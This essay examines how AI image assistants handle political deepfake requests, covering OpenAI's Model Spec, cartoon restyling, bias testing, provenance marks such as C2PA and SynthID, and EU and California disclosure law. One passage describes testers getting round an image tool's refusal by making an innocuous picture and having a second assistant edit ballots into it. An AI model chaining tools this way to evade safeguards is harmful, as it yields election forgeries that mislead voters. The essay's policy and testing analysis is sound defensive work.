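OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Model Spec, a long public document, as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. Models should follow instructions from the company, developers and users in a set order of priority, even when some people would dislike the result. OpenAI justifies this by saying it values "human autonomy and intellectual freedom".

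That favours fulfilling requests, but political use has limits. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) promises not to let anyone use the company's models for "targeted or scaled" manipulation or for "eroding participation in civic processes". The second phrase supports restyling a picture of armed men outside a polling place. Neither phrase clearly covers a user who wants one fake picture of a candidate's arrest, which might not be targeted or scaled until other people shared it.

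The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists the rules in an early 2025 version of the spec. One forbids helping with the targeted manipulation of political views. Another puts no topic off limits, apart from matters covered by a section called "Stay in bounds". Under a third, models should present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum. Together, these rules make it hard to refuse the picture of the king, or every picture of election fraud whatever its purpose.

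The list also includes a rule to comply with requests to transform restricted or sensitive content, which a user might cite to get the bystander removed. But unlike translating or summarizing a text, which should preserve the original's meaning, erasing a person changes what the photograph shows.

OpenAI intended "Stay in bounds" to cover every reason for a model to refuse a request. Providing a cartoon instead of a photograph isn't formally a refusal, so the company could restyle more and more requests without adding to those reasons, even though the result would be much the same as a refusal for a user who needed a photograph.

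The public may not share OpenAI's view of where to set limits on political content. The company compared people's rankings of possible answers with rankings based on its Model Spec, and the two agreed about 80 percent of the time. The disagreements clustered around the limits of speech, including political content.

### For and against restyling

Restyling can preserve the opinion behind a request for a fake photograph. In the 2024 study by Greene and colleagues, OpenAI blocked only one prompt every time it was sent, in every week of the study. The prompt came from a headline on the conservative site Newsmax saying that Kamala Harris had "staged a coup" against Joe Biden. The headline was an opinion about how Harris replaced Biden as the Democratic candidate, but the researchers' software had turned it into a request for a photograph of Harris carrying out a coup. By refusing, OpenAI blocked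 the opinion along with the fake. A cartoon of Harris walking off with Biden's chair would have expressed the opinion without being mistaken for evidence of a real event.

OpenAI gives much the same reason for its cartoon rule. Many political images don't need to be realistic. Fortune (2024) described one from the 2024 campaign that showed Trump riding a cat while holding an assault rifle, which would have worked just as well as a drawing.

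#### A cartoon can still carry a false claim

If a user asks for a cartoon of a named county clerk shredding ballots and shares it with the words "She did it again", readers may believe the clerk destroyed votes. A false story may not need a realistic picture. PolitiFact concluded that AI did not drive the spread of the stories about people eating pets, one of the main falsehoods of the 2024 campaign.

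Restyling is meant to remove false evidence, and the user could always have made the accusation in words. This answers the objection well for an unnamed poll worker but much less well for the clerk, because a cartoon of her committing a crime makes the accusation more vivid and easier to share while adding little comment. The assistant should refuse that request in any style unless the user can point to something the clerk has really done. Senators and presidents can tolerate more, since cartoonists have long accused them of crimes and readers know the convention.

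Ahmed, who worked on the Brennan Center's tests and praised ChatGPT's cartoons, also wrote that "in certain cases, the best answer is an outright refusal". His complaint was mainly about tools that altered one detail of a realistic picture, but the clerk is a good example of a case where a cartoon isn't enough.

#### Another tool can make the picture realistic

Ahmed's example shows how a half-measure can fail. When the researchers asked the generator Runway for a picture of someone tampering with mail ballots, it drew the scene with ordinary mail instead. They then uploaded the picture to Gemini and asked it to replace the mail with ballots, which it did.

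A cartoon is harder to convert into a fake photograph, because the second tool has to redraw everything. If that tool will make a realistic picture of ballot tampering, a forger could ask it for one directly, so the cartoon adds little beyond a composition to copy. The cartoon is more useful to a forger when the tool checks only the text of a request, because "Make this look like a photograph" sounds harmless and the ballot tampering appears only in the uploaded picture. Companies therefore need to check uploaded images, including cartoons made by their own assistants, against the same rule they apply to text.

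A popular assistant's default matters even when forgers have better tools. Greene and colleagues cite research that ordinary users, more than organised influence campaigns, produce most of the misleading political content on social media. Most ordinary users lack the skill or equipment to adapt and run an unrestricted model at home, so many would probably give up or post the cartoon. People who are determined to deceive will still find a way. Perez, an expert quoted by Connecticut Public, described taking a picture from Grok, cleaning it up in a graphics program and making it go viral.

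#### Honest users lose realistic pictures

The trainer of election workers has the strongest complaint, because a cartoon is fine for teaching people not to shred ballots but not for teaching them to notice a seal that someone has cut and glued back together. Deadpan satirists and film-makers planning a scene about a stolen election would also lose something.

Many of them have alternatives. The trainer can photograph a colleague with a real seal and a stack of sample ballots, which would probably teach the detail more accurately than a generated image. A satirist can often exaggerate the scene. The film-maker's loss is harder to avoid, though film-makers have long used artists' sketches to plan films.

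OpenAI could also verify some users. It already offers state election authorities and federally registered voting-system manufacturers special access to its models for cyber defence. A similar arrangement could give election offices realistic training pictures without the company having to take a trainer's explanation on trust. It wouldn't stop a picture from leaking after the course, so the word "SAMPLE" should still run across every ballot. It also wouldn't help a civics teacher with no official status.

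The more topics the rule covers, the more it burdens honest users. Restyling is easy to defend for a picture of shredded ballots but much harder to defend for a candidate's portrait.

### Would both parties get the same answer?

Deciding what is absurd is partly a political judgement. Greene and colleagues include AI images of Harris as a communist among prominent political deepfakes, while Fortune cited a Harris with a moustache and communist clothes as an example of how absurd the campaign's images were. They may have had different pictures in mind, but the subject alone doesn't determine whether an image is absurd. A voter who thinks Harris is a communist may see the clothes as a slight exaggeration, and someone who thinks a president rules like a monarch may see a picture of him in a crown the same way.

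A rule about style reduces this problem. People of any party can usually agree on whether a picture looks like a photograph, even if they disagree on whether Harris would wear the uniform, so OpenAI's cartoon rule is easier to apply evenly than Orlando's "element of the absurd." The company still makes a political choice when it decides which subjects to turn into cartoons. An even-handed rule has to cover both stories about stuffed ballot boxes, which are more popular on the American right, and stories about officials who keep people from voting, which are more popular on the left.

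Even a neutral rule may affect one party more. Raw Story's *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads* (2026) reports that the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, found more than 220 advertisements with AI-generated material in the midterm season, most of them with no disclosure to voters. Walker (2026), in *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Midterm Ads*, writes that the vast majority came from Republican campaigns and put their Democratic opponents in fictional scenes. Both outlets are hostile to Republicans, but if the pattern is right, a limit on realistic fakes of opponents would have restricted Republican campaigns more that year. That alone wouldn't make the limit biased, but answering the same request differently when the parties changed places would.

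Researchers can test that by sending an assistant pairs of requests that differ only in the politician's name and party. Existing studies come close to doing this. Greene and colleagues needed 25 headlines for each politician, and when they had too few, they took headlines about another politician and changed the name. All 25 of Tim Walz's came from headlines about Harris, his running mate. But they swapped names only within a party, and the other politicians' headlines described different events, so the headlines could explain a difference in how often requests about Harris and Trump were blocked.

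In a 2025 test reported by CJR, the Tow Center kept the scene constant, asking AI assistants for images of fifteen public figures, each at a protest. ChatGPT drew about half of them, including JD Vance, Kamala Harris and every candidate for mayor of New York. Meta AI refused only Taylor Swift, and Grok refused nobody. ChatGPT drew prominent people from both parties, which is mildly reassuring, but fifteen people is too small a sample to detect a modest bias, and some of those it wouldn't draw may have opted out.

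A better test might use 200 pairs of requests, such as one for an image of a Republican governor taking a bribe and one for a Democratic governor taking a bribe in the same office. Suppose the assistant treats both requests alike in 170 pairs and differently in the other 30. If it has no preference between the parties, each party should get the more lenient answer in about 15 of those 30. A split of at least 18 to 12 in either direction would happen by chance about one time in three, so it would be weak evidence of bias. A split of at least 24 to 6 would happen by chance only about once in 700 tests. The researchers should send each request several times, since OpenAI's inconsistency with paraphrases in 2024 shows that a single answer can easily be misleading.

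They should also look at the pictures, because an assistant could turn both governors into cartoons and still give one a friendly smile and the other a sneer. Reviewers from both parties could rate how harsh each cartoon was and how believable each realistic picture was, with the faces and party symbols covered. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) says ChatGPT shouldn't have political bias "in any direction", but it is about language models. The company could apply the same standard to its image rules and publish the results for each party.

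Some requests have no exact counterpart for the other party. A picture of a poll worker shredding ballots doesn't implicate either party by itself, although a caption can make it do so. The nearest match might be a picture of an official padlocking a polling place while voters queue outside. If an assistant restyled only one of those scenes, the company would have to explain the difference in terms of the harm each could do. People in both parties could then judge whether they would accept that explanation if the roles were reversed.

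## What should an assistant disclose, and what does the law require?

A newspaper can print "photo illustration" beside a picture, but an assistant hands over a file, and people who see the picture later will know that AI generated it only if someone tells them or the picture carries a mark. AI companies can mark pictures in several ways, and the European Union and California have required some of these since August 2026.

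### How each mark works and how it gets lost

Viewers can read a visible label without software, but it is the easiest mark to remove. Cropping removes a label in a corner, and an editing tool can paint over one elsewhere. Large letters across the middle would survive a crop but would also spoil the picture for honest users.

Provenance data is harder to forge. The C2PA standard, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, combines stored information with a cryptographic signature, roughly as follows:

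1. The company's software writes down facts about the picture, such as which tool made it.
2. It calculates a hash, a short code that comes out differently if anyone changes the picture.
3. It signs the facts and the hash with a secret key, and stores them in the file.
4. A viewer's software recalculates the hash and checks the signature against the company's public certificate. If somebody has altered the picture or the facts, the check fails.

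A forger therefore can't easily change "made by an AI tool" to "taken with a camera", but can remove the statement. A screenshot copies the image without the stored data, and some websites discard the data when they process uploads. Most genuine photographs have never carried C2PA data, so its absence doesn't show whether an image is genuine.

An invisible watermark is in the pixels, so a screenshot copies it too. A simplified example shows how software can detect it. The generator starts with a picture of a million pixels whose brightness typically varies by about 50 units, on a scale from 0 to 255. It secretly makes half the pixels one unit brighter and the other half one unit darker. A detector that has the list of brightened pixels compares the averages of the two halves. They would typically differ by about 0.1 by chance without a watermark, but they differ by about 2 with one, which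 is twenty times as much. Even a tenth of the picture would show a difference about six times what chance would produce, if the detector could line up the pattern.

SynthID, the watermark on pictures from both Gemini and ChatGPT, is more sophisticated than this, but heavy editing can still weaken a watermark, and detectors make mistakes. Google's checker gave two different results for the White House's altered arrest photograph.

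The last option is a note in the conversation, such as "I've drawn this as a cartoon because it shows election fraud." Only the user sees the note, so it doesn't inform other people who see the picture. But honest users can learn from it what the assistant changed and whether they have to label the picture before publishing it.

| Mark | Who can read it | What it can tell them | How it gets lost |
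|---|---|---|---|
| Visible label | Anyone who looks | A few words | Cropping, retouching |
| C2PA data | Anyone with checking software | Tool, edits, caption | Screenshots, some uploads |
| Invisible watermark | Anyone with the right detector | Usually which company's tool made it | Heavy editing, redrawing |
| Note in the conversation | The user | Anything | It stays in the conversation |

OpenAI is previewing a public website that checks a picture for C2PA data and a SynthID watermark from its own tools. A match is good evidence that the picture came from OpenAI. If the site finds nothing, the picture may still have come from another company's generator, or somebody may have removed the marks. The site also helps only viewers who are suspicious enough to visit it. Hidden marks are therefore mainly useful to fact-checkers and platforms, which can turn them into visible labels.

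### Newsroom terms inside a file

The news industry already has a vocabulary for how people make pictures, and a file can carry it. The International Press Telecommunications Council, or IPTC, which sets technical standards for news organisations, publishes a list of codes for a field called Digital Source Type. Several of them correspond to terms that picture editors use:

- *digitalCapture* is for media that somebody captured from real life with a digital camera or recorder, according to IPTC (2024). The news agency's photograph of the governor's rally would get this code.
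- *compositeSynthetic* is for a composite of camera images and synthetic elements. The magazine's cover would qualify if the art director cut the governor out of a photograph and placed him on a computer-generated ocean liner.
- *trainedAlgorithmicMedia* is for content that an AI algorithm created, such as a packed rally made from a text prompt.

IPTC also has codes for some harder cases. Many phones automatically merge several frames into one picture, and *computationalCapture* covers those pictures without implying that any of the content was made up. IPTC's *New Digital Source Type term added to support inpainting* describes a more specific code for composites in which AI has filled in part of a picture or extended it beyond its edges. An assistant could use that code if it filled the empty seats in a photograph of a real rally.

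These codes work inside C2PA data, so a company can sign them. A platform can also use them to show viewers a label. CEPIC's *Pinterest uses IPTC metadata to signal AI-generated images* reports that Pinterest, relying on the IPTC standard, may label a picture when it detects AI generation or modification.

However, the codes cover only half of the press's distinction. IPTC explains that they describe how a picture was created, not the intent behind it, so it deliberately has no code for "deepfake". A forged photograph of the governor taking a bribe would get the same code as a picture of him riding a dragon. OpenAI has suggested that social media companies could use provenance marks when deciding which civic content to recommend, but a platform that demoted everything marked as generated would demote honest satire along with the forgeries.

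An assistant could also add a caption to the image's metadata, such as "Illustration: the governor was not aboard a ship", much as a newspaper would print one under the picture. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *IPTC photo metadata properties* lists a description field that can hold a caption, alongside the field for the source type. Most people will never open the description field, but a picture researcher who finds the file years later probably will.

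### Meta's label and the "tiny speck"

In May 2024 Meta began labeling pictures on its platforms "Made with AI" when it found industry-standard signals of AI use in the file. Photographers soon found the label on real photographs. Engadget's *Meta changes its labels for AI-generated images after complaints from photographers* cites PetaPixel tests in which Photoshop's generative fill triggered the label even when the edit affected only a "tiny speck". Meta confirmed the problem in its account for Partnership on AI, *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*, and wrote that the label had surprised many creators.

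In 1990 the Associated Press allowed photographers to remove a speck of dust from a picture, but using the same tool to remove a bystander breaks the agency's rule. The signal in the file showed only that the photographer had used the tool. Meta's label, however, was a claim about how the whole picture was created, which for a photojournalist is close to an accusation of fakery.

Meta changed the label to "AI info", which people can click for details. Social Media Today thought this would spare artists and photographers from having to justify their work in the comments. It probably did, but mostly because the new label is so vague. It can appear on both a photograph with a speck removed and an image of an invented riot, so viewers have to click to find out whether the riot happened.

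Meta drew a better line for advertisements made with its own AI tools. It adds no label for minor changes such as resizing and colour correction. If the tools create or materially edit the picture, Meta discloses this in a menu in the corner, or at the top beside the word "Sponsored" if the picture includes a photorealistic AI-generated person. The rule sensibly separates correction from invention. Its special treatment of people is less convincing, because a realistic picture of a flooded town with nobody in it can also mislead.

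An assistant's maker can describe edits more precisely than Meta did in 2024, because its software has the user's request, the original photograph and the result. The software can record "brightened the face" or "added people to the crowd" instead of "used AI". If a witness asks an assistant to lighten a genuine photograph of a police beating, and the assistant labels the result as generated, a minister could cite the label as proof that the beating never happened.

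### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act sets duties for two groups. Providers, such as OpenAI and Google, must mark their systems' output in a form that software can read and give people a way to detect it. Deployers, meaning organisations and people who use the systems professionally, must tell viewers when a picture is a deep fake. These duties have applied since 2 August 2026, though providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December to add the marks. A company that breaks the rules faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller firms, the limit is the lower of the two.

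The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how to apply the article. They aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means. The guidelines' line between correction and invention is close to the Associated Press's. Under them, providers needn't mark a photograph after minor cropping, lightening or dust removal, but must mark it if their system adds, removes or replaces people in a way that changes the meaning, or alters a person's body shape or skin colour. Time's darkened Simpson and Newsweek's slimmer Martha Stewart would both need marks if somebody made them with AI today.

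The guidelines are looser than the press about edits to backgrounds. Removing a passer-by may be too minor to turn a photograph into a deep fake, although heavy AI editing of the background in a journalistic image may well mislead people. Removing the same person can therefore be harmless in an advertisement and deceptive in a news report. Tom Wheeler's test, which is based on what viewers expect, would give the same result.

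The Act defines a deep fake as content that resembles something existing, such as a person, place or event, and "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". The Commission reads "existing" to include anything that could plausibly exist, so an imaginary poll worker shredding ballots counts. A sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower doesn't count, and neither does a cartoon based on an existing picture of a historical event. Photorealism makes a picture more likely to be a deep fake but isn't decisive. Publishers also have to consider children, elderly people and others who are easier to fool, if they can expect them in the audience. This is more demanding than Newsday's test of what a "reasonable reader" would believe.

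When a deep fake is part of an evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work, deployers must still disclose it, but may do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work. One of the Commission's examples is an altered image that places a real politician in a scene clearly meant to mock his policies, which closely resembles the picture of the governor on a sinking ocean liner. Because the work must "evidently" be of this kind, the deployer must use the ordinary label if viewers could be unsure whether a picture is satire, or if it is also meant to inform them. A credit on page 3, like Newsweek's, would probably fail, because under the guidelines a disclosure isn't adequate if people can easily overlook it.

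Applied to a few versions of the governor's picture, all made or edited with AI, the guidelines give these answers:

| Picture | Hidden mark from the AI company | Visible label from a newspaper or campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Rally photograph, face lightened | No | No |
| Rally photograph, supporters added | Yes | Yes |
| Realistic arrest that never happened | Yes | Yes |
| Realistic governor on a sinking liner, plainly satirical | Yes | Yes, in a less intrusive form |
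| Cartoon of the governor on the liner | Yes | Probably not |

Among the American newspapers, the Austin American-Statesman came closest to this rule, because it wanted a photo illustration to be either labelled or obvious. Article 50 doesn't forbid a realistic fake that carries a proper label. The Act exempts AI-written text on public matters if a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility, but it has no such exemption for deep fakes, even if an editor has approved the picture.

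The largest gap concerns private users. The guidelines exclude people who make deep fakes in a personal capacity and post them on social media, so a man who generates a picture of a candidate's arrest for fun and shares it with thousands of strangers does not have to label it. Garina (2026) wrote in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* that the draft guidelines might have required individuals to disclose deep fakes on matters of public interest. The provider must still put its hidden mark in the man's picture. Very large platforms may also have to address deceptive pictures under a separate law, the Digital Services Act, which lists prominent markings among the measures they can take against serious risks. Those markings could cover pictures made with any tool, including Photoshop.

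### The EU's code of practice

Companies can show that they comply with Article 50 by following the voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which the European Commission published on 10 June 2026 and later judged adequate. The code has one section for providers and one for deployers, and it adds no duties beyond those in the Act. It includes an optional EU icon in three variants, which a publisher can put on a picture instead of designing its own label.

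Providers who sign the code agree to use several marks together because, Garina reports, no single technique can yet meet all of the Act's requirements that marks be effective, reliable, robust and compatible with other companies' systems. OpenAI combined C2PA data with SynthID for the same reason. Deployers who sign agree to place labels where people will notice them immediately and to embed them in the content unless the website can display them over it, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The code repeats that disclosure can be more flexible for satire but, as Garina points out, gives no detailed guidance on what a satirist should do.

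The European Commission's *Strong backing for the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content* (2026) lists 266 organisations that had signed at least one section of the code by 18 November. OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic signed the section for providers. xAI and Midjourney are not on the list. They must still obey Article 50 if they offer their generators in Europe, but they have to prove compliance some other way and can expect more questions from regulators.

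### California lets the user choose

California's AI Transparency Act began to apply on 2 August 2026, the same day as Article 50. The legislature had planned to start it in January but postponed it through AB 853. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) explains that the act covers generative AI services that are publicly accessible in California and have more than a million monthly visitors or users.

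The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* requires a provider to include a latent (hidden) disclosure, but only to offer users the option of a manifest (visible) one. If the user accepts, the visible disclosure must be clear and conspicuous and, as far as technically possible, permanent or "extraordinarily difficult to remove". The provider must also offer a free tool that checks whether its own system made or altered a picture.

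An honest campaign can therefore get a durable label on its picture, but because a forger can decline one, the public has to rely on the hidden mark, which helps only if somebody looks for it. BillSponsor's *California Assembly Bill 853* tries to make that more likely by requiring large platforms, from January 2027, to detect provenance data that follows widely adopted standards. From January 2028, makers of new cameras and other recording devices must also let users add a hidden disclosure to what they capture. The camera requirement could be the most useful for news, because it gives genuine photographs a mark of their own. A photographer whose picture of a minister taking money already carries that mark can defend it much more easily if the minister calls it fake.

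The European and Californian rules on hidden marks are similar enough for a company to build one system for both. *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (California Senate, 2026) reports that three chairs of the working group that drafted the European marking rules said California's law had played an "instrumental role" in their work. The main difference is in visible labels, which Europe requires from professionals who publish deep fakes and California's act leaves to the user.

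### Can a state make a satirist label a joke?

California also tried to regulate political deepfakes directly with a 2024 law, AB 2839, but a federal judge blocked it. The law let people who received materially deceptive election content sue for damages. It defined such content partly as media that would falsely appear to a reasonable person to be "an authentic record", a phrase that almost exactly matches the press's idea of a documentary photograph. Satire and parody were exempt only if they carried a label.

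Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos under the name "Mr. Reagan", had made a parody that imitated Kamala Harris's voice. He and The Babylon Bee, a satirical website, challenged the law. According to the earlier order in *Kohls v. Bonta*, California's lawyers argued that the law restricted only knowing falsehoods that caused tangible harm, and that its exemption for labelled satire was constitutional. Judge John Mendez blocked most of the law in October 2024 while the case continued, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel", according to Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California*.

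In August 2025 Judge Mendez struck down a companion law to AB 2839 that required platforms to act against deceptive election content (Spoto, 2025, *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*). He then struck down AB 2839 as well (Mendez, 2025, *Kohls v. Bonta*). He held that a compulsory disclaimer would "kill the joke" and placed an undue burden on speakers, as quoted on the website of Kohls's lawyers (Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, *Kohls v. Bonta*). He also found the law too vague, partly because California couldn't tell him whether Kohls's video broke it.

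California appealed to the Ninth Circuit on 19 September 2025 and filed its opening brief the following January. In *Brief of Amici Curiae Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and TechFreedom* (2026), dated 18 March, two civil liberties and technology policy groups asked the court to uphold the ruling.

A professional satirist in Paris has to disclose a realistic deep fake somehow, but under Mendez's ruling California can't enforce its own labelling rule against a satirist in Los Angeles. The judge's argument is strongest for deadpan jokes, which work only if viewers briefly believe them. It is weaker for an absurd picture, because a small "satire" label tells most viewers little that they can't already see. In experiments, that label also worked unusually well on people who had missed the joke. The ruling concerned one statute's disclaimer, so it doesn't show that every label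 would be unconstitutional.

The First Amendment limits only governments, so OpenAI is free to label every picture ChatGPT draws, or to refuse requests. But a company that values satire has its own reasons not to spoil it with a label. California's AI Transparency Act seems less exposed to the objection in *Kohls*, because the mark it requires is invisible and doesn't interfere with the joke.

OpenAI also supports a federal bill, S. 1213, that would ban knowingly distributing materially deceptive AI-generated content about federal candidates. If Congress passes it, courts will probably face some of the same questions.

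### Which marks for which picture?

Every generated picture should carry signed C2PA data with the right IPTC code, and an invisible watermark in case the data gets lost. These marks barely burden an honest user. They should identify the tool and not the person, since someone who mocks a vindictive government has good reason to stay anonymous. The European Commission similarly says in its guidelines that companies shouldn't process information about a picture's creator in order to mark it.

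A cartoon usually needs no more than that in the file, because viewers can see from its style that it isn't a photograph. Courtroom sketches and other drawings used as records are exceptions and should have a visible label. If the assistant provides a cartoon when the user asked for a photograph, it should say so in the conversation and explain why, so the user doesn't have to guess whether it misunderstood.

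When an assistant makes a realistic picture of an invented event, it should by default add a visible label, close enough to the main subject that cropping the label out would damage the scene. The wording should cover both how the picture was made and what didn't happen, for example "AI image: this rally did not take place", because experiments found that such labels lowered belief more than labels that only mentioned AI. The assistant can warn the user that a business or campaign publishing the picture in Europe may have to keep the label. For a private joke that could do little harm, such as a picture of the governor losing a fight with a goose, it seems reasonable to let the user turn the label off.

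For an edited news photograph, a record of the changes matters more than a label. If the original file has C2PA data from a camera, the assistant should keep it and add a record of each change, so that an editor can see what was done and ask for the original. The EU doesn't require providers to keep a full history, but comparing two versions of an arrest photograph exposed the White House's edit. A visible label on a photograph that was only corrected would repeat Meta's mistake, but if the edit changed the content, the label should name the change. "Two people removed" would have told The Economist's readers much more about its Obama picture than "photo illustration". The picture still wouldn't be acceptable as news, and an assistant shouldn't help someone who says he plans to file it as news.

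### When can a label replace a refusal?

To choose between labelling a picture and refusing to make it, a company can imagine that the label disappears an hour after the user gets the picture. If the company would still be content to have made it, a label is enough. The flattering portrait of the candidate outside the state capitol passes this test, since an unlabelled copy would do little harm.

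A label isn't enough for a realistic picture of her arrest, because the person most likely to remove it is also the most likely to do harm with the picture. A cartoon is the better answer. The assistant should refuse to make the picture of a named county clerk shredding ballots, because the accusation would remain even if the label were permanent.

The European Commission warns that a label has no effect on whether a picture is legal under other rules, and that authorities should judge a labelled deep fake as if the label weren't there.
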